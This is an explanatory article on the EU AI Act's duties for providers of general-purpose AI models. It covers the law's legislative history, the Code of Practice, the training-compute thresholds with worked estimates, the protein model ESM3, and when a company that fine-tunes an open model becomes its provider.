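# Regulation of general-purpose AI models: transparency, copyright and systemic-risk duties

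## What the rules require and how they came about

A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and serve as a component of many different products. The large language models behind chatbots and coding agents are typical examples. Several governments now place legal duties on the companies that develop such models, separate from any rules on how customers use them. The most comprehensive set of duties is in Chapter V of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It requires developers to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, secure them against attack and report serious incidents. China, South Korea and some US states have their own rules, which partly overlap with the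 EU's.

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce it through its AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models. The Commission's first draft of the Act was a law about products and contained none of these provisions. Negotiators added the duties on models during the negotiations, some of them very late.

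### From products to models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and modelled it on EU product-safety law, which makes the manufacturer responsible for the finished product. The draft gave the equivalent role to the company supplying an AI system, meaning a finished product or service, and its obligations increased with the risk of the intended use. For example, software for screening job applicants would face strict requirements, but a spam filter would not (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). The Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the later political deal.

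This scheme did not provide for general-purpose models, beyond one passage in the draft calling for suppliers of pre-trained models and other software components to cooperate with the maker of the system "as appropriate". The Commission had narrow models in mind, trained for a single task such as classifying images. The arrangement works tolerably well for an applicant-screening company that trains a small model on its own records, but badly if the company builds on another developer's large language model, because it cannot find out by itself what went into the training or how the developer tested the result. Thousands of other products may also use the same model.

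The EU was already debating how to treat general-purpose AI before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, although many accounts credit the launch with forcing the change. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that pressed for rules on models, used a consultation to point out the gap on general-purpose AI in the draft AI Act. That November the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, added text to exclude it. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the text, under which offering a general-purpose system would not "as such" trigger any obligation. The French presidency took the opposite course in 2022. By 6 December 2022, the date of the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the governments had agreed to extend certain high-risk requirements to general-purpose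 systems, with a later implementing act to settle how. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that a developer could have avoided these requirements by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

EU governments had taken up the problem a year before ChatGPT, but they still approached it only through how models were used. The European Parliament dropped that restriction in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023. Developers of foundation models (then the term for GPAI models) would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, whatever product the model ended up in. Developers of generative models would also have to publish summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data.

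In November 2023 members of Parliament walked out of a negotiating session after member states asked to exempt foundation models, according to IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation*. France, Germany and Italy then wrote a joint paper, which Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) made public. They argued that the risks lie in applications of AI, so the law should regulate those. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for models, with no sanctions at first and with model cards describing each model's abilities and limits. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said Europe had to leave the technology itself unregulated if it wanted to play "in the top AI league".

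The three governments had a fair point about products like the screening tool, because whether such a tool discriminates depends a good deal on how its maker sets it up and how employers use it. The point is much weaker for harms that aren't specific to one product. The Act's recitals include the danger that a model makes it easier to develop a biological weapon. If a model does, that danger is present in every chatbot built on it, and the companies that build those chatbots can rarely retrain the model.

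After more than 22 hours of talks that began on 6 December 2023, the negotiators agreed on binding duties in two tiers. They partly met the demand for codes by allowing a code of practice to supply the detail, while the duties themselves would be enforceable by law. Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. The Act entered into force that August.

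### Who is who: one model and one product

The duties depend on a few definitions. To illustrate them, suppose a software company in Lyon builds the screening tool on GPT-5, a model from the US company OpenAI.

GPT-5 is the *model*. The screening tool is an *AI system* because it adds an interface and other components that make the model usable for a purpose. ChatGPT, OpenAI's own chatbot, is also an AI system.

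OpenAI is the *provider* of the model, even though it is based in San Francisco. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the current Act, defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, for payment or free of charge. The Lyon company is a *downstream provider*, a company that builds an AI system on a model, often someone else's. It is responsible for the tool as the provider of a system, and would take on a model provider's duties only if it altered GPT-5 substantially.

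*Placing on the market* means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did this when it first offered GPT-5 to customers in the Union, not when it later signed up the Lyon company. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from spring 2025, a provider also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and offers that system. OpenAI would therefore have placed GPT-5 on the market even if it had sold only ChatGPT. There is an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to any product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it never covers the most capable models.

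Most duties begin with that first release, but some of the work has to start earlier. A provider needs to keep records during training so that it can document the process later. Once it knows that a model will reach the computing threshold for the upper tier, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, even if training is still going on.

### The two tiers

Articles 53 and 55 contain the main duties. The table follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces.

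| Provision | Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) | Keep technical documentation on the model, its training and testing, and the results of its evaluation; hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request | Every provider, except for openly released models without systemic risk |
| Article 53(1)(b) | Give downstream providers the information they need to build on the model | Every provider, with the same exception |
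| Article 53(1)(c) | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining | Every provider |
| Article 53(1)(d) | Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on the AI Office's template | Every provider |
| Article 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | Providers of models with systemic risk |
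| Article 55(1)(b) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Article 55(1)(c) | Track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Article 55(1)(d) | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Providers of models with systemic risk |

*Systemic risk* here means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its provider used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) to train it, and the European Commission can designate other models. In spring 2025 the Commission counted only "a handful of companies" in this tier. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative within it.

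The two tiers resemble those of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which places general obligations on all platforms and heavier ones on the very large. Article 53(1)(b) directly addresses the Lyon company's difficulty, since the company can now insist on learning what GPT-5 can and cannot do. Article 55 does little for the company as a customer. Its duties protect the public against dangers that no single downstream company could see or control, and they are the Act's furthest departure from its origins in product safety.

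### The Code, the Guidelines and the template

Much of this wording is open-ended, including "sufficiently detailed" and the requirement for adequate cybersecurity. Christoph Winter, general editor of a new scholarly commentary on Chapter V, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions allow more than one reasonable reading. Three documents from July 2025 narrow the range of possible readings.

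The Commission wrote the Guidelines, which give its non-binding interpretation of which models and companies the duties cover. The AI Office drew up the template that every GPAI provider must use for its training-data summary. The Code of Practice is voluntary and describes how to comply, with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two chapters correspond to Article 53 and concern all providers, while the third corresponds to Article 55. The Code could also have covered the training-data summary, which Article 56 lists as a subject for codes, but the AI Office kept the template separate, so a company cannot avoid it by declining to sign the Code.

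Thirteen unpaid independent experts drafted the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, who both signed the cover letter to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025). Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on three drafts. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which drew complaints, although Article 56 gives providers a larger part in the drafting than anyone else. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

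Verfassungsblog (2025), an early critique, objected that this process had no structured rules, whereas a regulation governs how European technical standards are made. The criticism is fair on procedure, since the chairs did not have to reach consensus, nobody took a formal vote, and it is hard to say whether the experts, the AI Office or the companies were responsible for the outcome. But the process did produce a usable text in under a year.

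Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code of Practice, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 full signatories in April 2026. By 9 September 2026 it listed 21, as eight small organisations had dropped off and one had joined. The large signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, stayed on the list. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on it.

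Meta had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and included measures that went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to Outlook Business (2025), the company said that it supported AI safety but regarded the transparency and copyright rules as harmful. The Act lets providers of less capable models sign up to only the part of the Code that covers Article 53. It does not mention signing only the safety and security chapter, but the Commission accepted xAI's choice on the understanding that xAI must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

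The US government sided with the companies and accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

### What a signature is worth

Commentators have sometimes overstated the Code's legal force. The title of LexisNexis' *EU General-Purpose AI Draft Code* (2024) links the draft to a "presumption of conformity", and Verfassungsblog compared the Code's effect with that of harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under a presumption of conformity, a company that follows such a standard counts as compliant on every point the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why.

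Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but only compliance with a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity. The European Commission confirms in its questions and answers that the Code gives no such presumption, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) agrees. Adherence to the Code is therefore evidence of compliance, which the AI Office may judge insufficient. No harmonised standard for GPAI models exists yet, so no provider currently has the presumption.

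It was unclear when even this lesser effect would begin, because the Act refers to an "approved" code without making clear what counts as approval. Article 56, as enacted in 2024, has two procedures. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, assess whether a code is adequate. The Commission may then give the code "general validity" across the EU by an implementing act. In spring 2025 the Commission tied reliance on the Code to the second procedure. By July it had changed its position, and its guidance on signing treated the adequacy assessment as enough (European Commission, 2025). The AI Office and the Board published favourable assessments on 1 August 2025.

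In practice, companies that sign the Code get more favourable treatment from the AI Office. It concentrates on whether they keep to the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Companies that do not sign must report what they do instead and explain why it is enough, for instance with a gap analysis that compares their measures with those in the Code. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta may therefore have to compare its measures with those in the Code it rejected. This gives some support to Kaplan's complaint, and Verfassungsblog was right to predict that the Code would shape how the Commission reads the law. The pressure to follow the Code is limited, however, because a provider can persuade the AI Office that another method is adequate, and a signatory can withdraw at any time.

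### The dates, and what the 2026 Omnibus changed

The duties applied immediately to models placed on the market on or after 2 August 2025. Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could advise and ask questions but could not compel answers. It then gained its formal powers, including the power to impose fines. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

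OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which puts it in the older group. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off, so it had no grace period if it counts as a new model. It might not, because the Commission considers successive stages in the development of one model to be the same model.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which mainly delayed existing requirements. Most requirements for high-risk systems in listed fields such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already under EU safety law on 2 August 2028. The legislators explained the delay by saying that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The Omnibus also banned AI practices that generate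 non-consensual sexual deepfakes (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and gave some providers until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

The dates for the duties on GPAI models and for the start of enforcement did not change, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirmed. Standards for these models are also missing, but providers have been able to work from the Code in the meantime.

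The more important change for model developers is the AI Office's wider role, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the amendments. The Office now also enforces the Act's transparency rules and prohibitions for AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). OpenAI therefore has the same supervisor for GPT-5 and ChatGPT, while national authorities still supervise the Lyon company's screening tool. OpenAI must already give the Lyon company information about GPT-5, but because of the delay, most of the high-risk requirements that this information is meant to help the company meet will not apply to it until December 2027.

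## Which models are covered: compute thresholds and the protein model ESM3

The Act defines both GPAI models and those with systemic risk by what they can do. Capability is hard to measure, so the Commission relies heavily on the amount of computation used in training. The Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk, and the Guidelines set a lower one of 10^23 FLOP for GPAI models, but neither is conclusive. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, probably falls outside both categories, although some researchers think it could help someone develop a biological weapon.

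### The definition and the lower threshold

Under Article 3(63), a GPAI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into various downstream systems, regardless of how the provider places it on the market. The definition excludes models still in pre-release research, development or prototyping. However, Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

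A developer cannot tell from this wording how many tasks are enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore contain an indicative two-part test. The training compute must exceed 10^23 FLOP, and the model must be able to generate language (as text or audio) or generate images or video from a text prompt.

The threshold is based on recital 98, in the Act's preamble. Under that recital, a model with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable values in a neural network) should count as general if it learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, for instance by predicting missing words. The Commission estimated that eight widely used models of roughly that size each used between 7.5×10^22 and 6.5×10^23 FLOP to train. It had proposed a different threshold in its public consultation, based partly on models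 that universities and non-profits had trained for research with less compute. It later excluded those models because they didn't represent what the Act should cover.

The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video generators are usually narrower, but includes them because they can produce many kinds of visual content.

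The Commission's example of a model in scope is one trained on a broad range of internet text with 10^24 FLOP. It also gives nine examples of models out of scope, six of which pass the indicative test. These six include models for transcribing speech, increasing the resolution of images and generating songs with lyrics, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. They are out of scope because they perform only a narrow set of tasks. A chess program or weather model with the same compute fails the test because it generates neither language nor pictures. However, a model that fails the test is still a GPAI model if, exceptionally, it is general enough. The test is therefore a starting point, and a dispute would depend on the wording of Article 3(63), which only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret authoritatively.

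### Working out the compute

Most developers can estimate their training compute with one multiplication. For a large language model that uses all its parameters on every token (a word or part of a word), the Commission accepts this approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 is there because training a neural network takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

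Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) = 6.3×10^24 FLOP, which is 63 times the lower threshold of 10^23 but below the upper threshold of 10^25. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the upper threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model would pass the lower threshold after about 240 billion tokens and would need almost 24 trillion to reach the upper one.

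Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used Nvidia H100 chips for 370,000 chip-hours. At half of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, this comes to about 6.5×10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks.

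The Commission allows a 30% error margin for either method. A provider could therefore estimate 9×10^24 in good faith when the true figure is above the upper threshold.

### What counts as training compute

Only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts toward the lower threshold. For the upper threshold, the Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation. The European Commission interprets this to mean that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

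| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the larger "parent" model that a smaller one learns to imitate (distillation) | No |
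| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |
| Evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. The Commission reasons that the developer could not have found the best 10 without producing the rest.

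The list does not name reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to improve reasoning and coding. In this method, the model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The adjustments clearly count because they update parameters. Generating the attempts very probably counts too, both under the general rule and by analogy with discarded synthetic data. If a separate reward model produces the scores, training that model does not count.

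Under these rules, the 70-billion-parameter model could move into the systemic-risk tier without any new pre-training. Its pre-training compute is 3.7×10^24 FLOP below the upper threshold. The model would cross that threshold if its developer used more than the difference on reinforcement learning and private synthetic data.

### Entering and leaving the systemic-risk tier

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which it defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

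The European Commission expects providers to estimate the total training compute before they begin a large pre-training run, since they have to plan and allocate the hardware in advance. The developer of the 405-billion-parameter model would see from this estimate that the model was going to exceed the threshold, and would then have two weeks to notify the Commission. It would have to report the estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life, including after release.

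The provider can also use the notification to contest the classification, under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*. It has to show that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which the provider can support with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is not finished. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model safe. It considers that such a model still poses systemic risks and that the safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duties.

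Contesting the classification does not suspend those duties. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when the Commission informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

The legal standard also changes over time, because "the most advanced models" in 2026 are far more capable than those of 2023, when negotiators agreed on the two tiers. The Commission says that it does not treat high-impact capabilities as a fixed level and that it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. A developer whose model only just passes 10^25 today should therefore have a better chance of rebutting the presumption than in 2023.

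Models below the threshold enter the tier by designation. The Commission can designate a GPAI model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute and the types of input and output. The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

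The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if its provider failed to notify. In that case, the duties apply from the day the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### ESM3: a protein model outside both tiers

A language model fits this scheme fairly well, but a powerful model in another field may not. EvolutionaryScale released one such model, the protein model ESM3, in June 2024. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* that ESM3 works with three descriptions of a protein: its amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function. The developers trained it by hiding parts of these descriptions and having it predict them. A user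 can then supply a few parts of the description of a protein that does not exist, and the model fills in the rest.

The developers used ESM3 to design a new green fluorescent protein, the kind that makes some jellyfish glow. The new protein, named esmGFP, worked in the laboratory even though only 58% of its sequence matched the closest known fluorescent protein. The developers estimated that natural evolution would take over 500 million years to produce a difference of that size.

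A tool for designing useful proteins could also help someone design harmful ones. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They want its provider to be required to assess and reduce this risk, but conclude that the Act does not currently regulate the model in a meaningful way.

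ESM3 comes in three sizes, and Hayes and colleagues report the compute for each, including two training runs at the smallest size.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | about 80 billion | 6.72×10^20 | 0.7% |
| 1.4 billion | about 320 billion | 2.7×10^21 | 2.7% |
| 7.7 billion | about 550 billion | 2.47×10^22 | 25% |
| 98.5 billion | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07×10^24 | 10.7 times |

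Only the largest version of ESM3 exceeds 10^23 FLOP, and its compute is roughly a tenth of the upper threshold. Qureshi and colleagues mistakenly attribute that compute to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is open for anyone to download and run. The error affects their argument because they concentrate on this version, which meets neither the compute nor the language criterion of the indicative test.

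The Act's text is more favourable to their case. Even the open version fits the description in recital 98, since it has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on billions of proteins. Recital 110 includes lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks. Qureshi and colleagues point out that Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a type of input or output that the Commission should consider. The legislators evidently had biological risks in mind, but only GPAI models can be designated, so ESM3 would first have to meet the definition in Article 3(63). The examples of text, audio, images and video in recital 99 suggest that the legislators were thinking of models with much broader uses.

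The Guidelines narrow the definition further. ESM3 accepts keywords describing a protein's function, but it produces proteins and does not hold a conversation or write text. The Commission's examples also exclude models that only simulate physical systems. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Guidelines offer no clear way to classify ESM3 as a GPAI model. This goes slightly too far, since the Commission makes an exception for models that fail the indicative test but are still general.

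Whether ESM3 qualifies for that exception depends on how one counts tasks. It can generate new proteins, predict their structure, find sequences that fold into a given shape and identify likely functions. A biologist would regard these as distinct tasks, and researchers previously built separate tools for some of them. But they all concern proteins, whereas a typical language model can draft a contract, translate a letter and write software. The Commission's narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning of "general-purpose" better. The broader reading can also be defended, and it would better serve the Act's stated concern with biological weapons.

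The evidence of danger is also limited. Qureshi and colleagues call their ratings of the seven steps subjective and did not test them in experiments. They acknowledge that other researchers consider current biological tools unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. As a precaution, the developers removed data on viruses from the open version's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents, according to Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. The two larger versions are available only through an online service with safety filters. Someone with the open weights could still train the model further on viral data, and another developer might take no precautions.

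The paper proposes four remedies. The Commission could designate ESM3 under a broad reading of the current text, or it could revise the Guidelines, either to drop the language requirement or to recognise generality within a specialist field. Legislators could amend the Act so that a model no longer has to be general-purpose to be designated, or they could regulate biological models through other laws, such as export controls.

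Dropping the language requirement would achieve less than the paper implies. It would bring in the largest ESM3 and probably ESMC 6B, a later protein model from the same project that took 2.37×10^23 FLOP according to AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*. The small open ESM3 would still fall below the compute threshold. Providers of the models that were covered would have only the lower-tier duties, such as a copyright policy and a training-data summary, which do nothing about biological weapons. To address those risks, the Commission would have to designate the model and show that a specialist protein model matches the most advanced models in capability or impact. An amendment to the Act, or a law written for biological tools, would take longer but address the problem directly.

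### Is compute a good measure?

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but uses it because it is fairly easy to estimate and combines model size and the amount of data in one number. Developers also know it in advance. Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but they are available only after much of the training is done, and developers can train for particular tests. Lawmakers in California and New York also chose compute thresholds for their laws on frontier models.

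An obvious weakness of compute thresholds is that they can miss distilled models. Suppose a company uses the 405-billion-parameter model to write 100 billion tokens of private training text, then trains its own 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including that text. Generating the text takes about 8×10^22 FLOP and the training about 7.2×10^23. The total is less than a tenth of the upper threshold, since the 3.8×10^25 FLOP used to train the parent model does not count. The small model may still acquire some of the parent's abilities with very little compute.

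The gap is smaller when a provider distils its own model, because the Commission counts successive stages of development as one model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interprets this to mean that smaller variants of a covered model are still GPAI models. (A company that modifies another provider's model usually takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute.)

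Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses when answering. Many recent models give better answers when they can work through a problem at length or try several solutions, so two models with the same training compute may differ greatly in what they can do.

As training methods improve, developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. A fixed threshold therefore misses more and more models that would have counted as highly capable when negotiators set it. As training budgets grow, more models also exceed the threshold, including some that are no longer close to the frontier.

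These objections apply much more strongly to compute as a final test than as a first filter, which is how the Act uses it. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the upper tier, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. These two corrections are unlikely to work equally well. A provider has good reason to contest a classification it considers wrong, but no reason to draw attention to a model below the threshold, so the Commission and the scientific panel have to find those models themselves. For a specialist model like ESM3, designation may not be available at all.

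*Article 51* requires the European Commission to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to amend the threshold or add benchmarks when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. Algorithmic improvements, which the article mentions, are a reason to lower the threshold, because models now need less compute to reach the same abilities. But the upper tier is for the most advanced models, and their growing training budgets are a reason to raise the threshold. Benchmarks could relieve some of this tension. According to JRC (2025), experts convened by the Commission's Joint Research Centre produced six reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds.

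The 2026 Omnibus did not change the threshold, which was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Outsiders can only estimate how many models exceed it, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the public database of the research group Epoch AI showed 12 notable models above the threshold in April 2026. The true number is probably higher, because that count covers only notable models and predates later releases.

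## Fine-tuned and openly released models: who carries the duties

Many companies download a model that another developer has released openly, train it further on their own material and sell the result. According to the AI Act's preamble, such changes can produce a new model, but the Act contains no test for when the company making them becomes its provider. The Commission supplied a test based on compute in its Guidelines, but few companies currently meet it. The original developer may also be exempt from some duties because it released the model openly. For many modified models, therefore, nobody has a legal duty to write technical documentation.

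### One open model and a company that changes it

Suppose the Lyon company replaces GPT-5 with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in its screening tool. The US chipmaker NVIDIA released the model on 11 August 2026, nine days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. Anyone can download its weights (the trained parameters) under a permissive licence called OpenMDW, and NVIDIA (2026) recommends one version for further training and adaptation to particular fields. The Lyon company trains the model on job advertisements, CVs and employment law in several languages. It uses the adapted model in its own tool and also sells that model to other makers of recruitment software.

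According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), the model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them on each token, and its pre-training covered more than 20 trillion tokens. The formula from the previous section gives a rough figure for the compute if one counts only the active parameters:

6 × (3×10^9) × (20×10^12) = 3.6×10^23 FLOP

By this estimate, Nemotron is a GPAI model under the indicative test but is far below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. The true figure is somewhat higher, because 20 trillion tokens is a minimum and the estimate excludes any training after pre-training.

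### The one-third rule

Under the Guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission uses compute as an indicator and expects a significant change if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original, which for Nemotron is 1.2×10^23 FLOP.

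If the original figure is unknown and the modifier cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3×10^22) for an ordinary GPAI model and a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) for a model with systemic risk.

| Further training of Nemotron | Compute added (FLOP) | Share of the original | Above the limit? | Above the fallback limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 1.8×10^17 | 0.00005% | No | No |
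| 2 billion tokens | 3.6×10^19 | 0.01% | No | No |
| 2 trillion tokens | 3.6×10^22 | 10% | No | Yes |
| 8 trillion tokens | 1.44×10^23 | 40% | Yes | Yes |

The Lyon company cannot use the fallback, since NVIDIA has published enough information for the company to make an estimate. If NVIDIA had kept the number of tokens secret, training on 2 trillion tokens would have been enough to make the company a provider. For a model above the relevant threshold, the fallback is never more generous than the normal rule, so customers can take on duties because a developer withheld information.

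The company and NVIDIA train the same number of parameters, so the rule here depends on the amount of data. The company becomes a provider if it trains on more than about 6.7 trillion tokens, a third of what NVIDIA used. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. Under a fixed threshold, a company working with a large model would become a provider after training on much less data.

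Fine-tuning for a particular industry usually takes far less data than that. A Commission spokesperson pointed out in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that many European businesses do not develop their own models, and the rule leaves most of those that adapt one outside the duties. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

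For small, efficient models, that future may be close. Under the previous section's hardware assumptions, 1.2×10^23 FLOP takes about 67,000 chip-hours, or four weeks on 100 H100 chips. Training text is also available. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists more than 10 trillion tokens of published pre-training data for the Nemotron family.

If the Lyon company trained on 2 trillion tokens every six months, adding 10% of the original compute each time, its total added compute would pass a third of the original in the fourth round. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Guidelines do not settle whether such rounds count together, and advises companies to keep a running total. The advice is sensible because the Commission already looks at a model over its whole life when it applies the systemic-risk threshold.

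It can also be unclear who made the modification. If the company had fine-tuned GPT-5 through OpenAI's online service, the new weights would have stayed on OpenAI's servers. The Commission regards control of the weights as an important factor, so OpenAI might count as the modifier. With Nemotron, the company is clearly the modifier, because it has its own copy of the model.

The original developer has more freedom to modify a model without creating a new one. NVIDIA could train Nemotron on another 8 trillion tokens, and the Commission would still consider it the same model. The Commission's preliminary approach of spring 2025 was much stricter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a developer's own modification would have created a distinct model if it used more than about 3×10^21 FLOP.

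### What the company owes above and below the line

If the Lyon company trains on 8 trillion tokens, it becomes a provider, but its duties are limited to the modification. It must document what it changed and inform the companies that buy the model. Its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the 8 trillion tokens it added. A provider outside the EU would also have to appoint a representative in the EU.

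The limit matters a great deal because the company could not reconstruct how NVIDIA chose and processed the original 20 trillion tokens. But it also means the company's customers have a legal right to information about the changes, but possibly not about the original model.

The position is very different for a model with systemic risk. Suppose the company started from the 405-billion-parameter model in the previous section, which took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train. It would become a provider only after adding about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. The modified model would then count as a systemic-risk model, and the company would have to notify the Commission and meet the extra duties for that tier. The Guidelines do not expressly limit these duties to the modification. The Commission's reason is that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such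 a large change would affect the risks.

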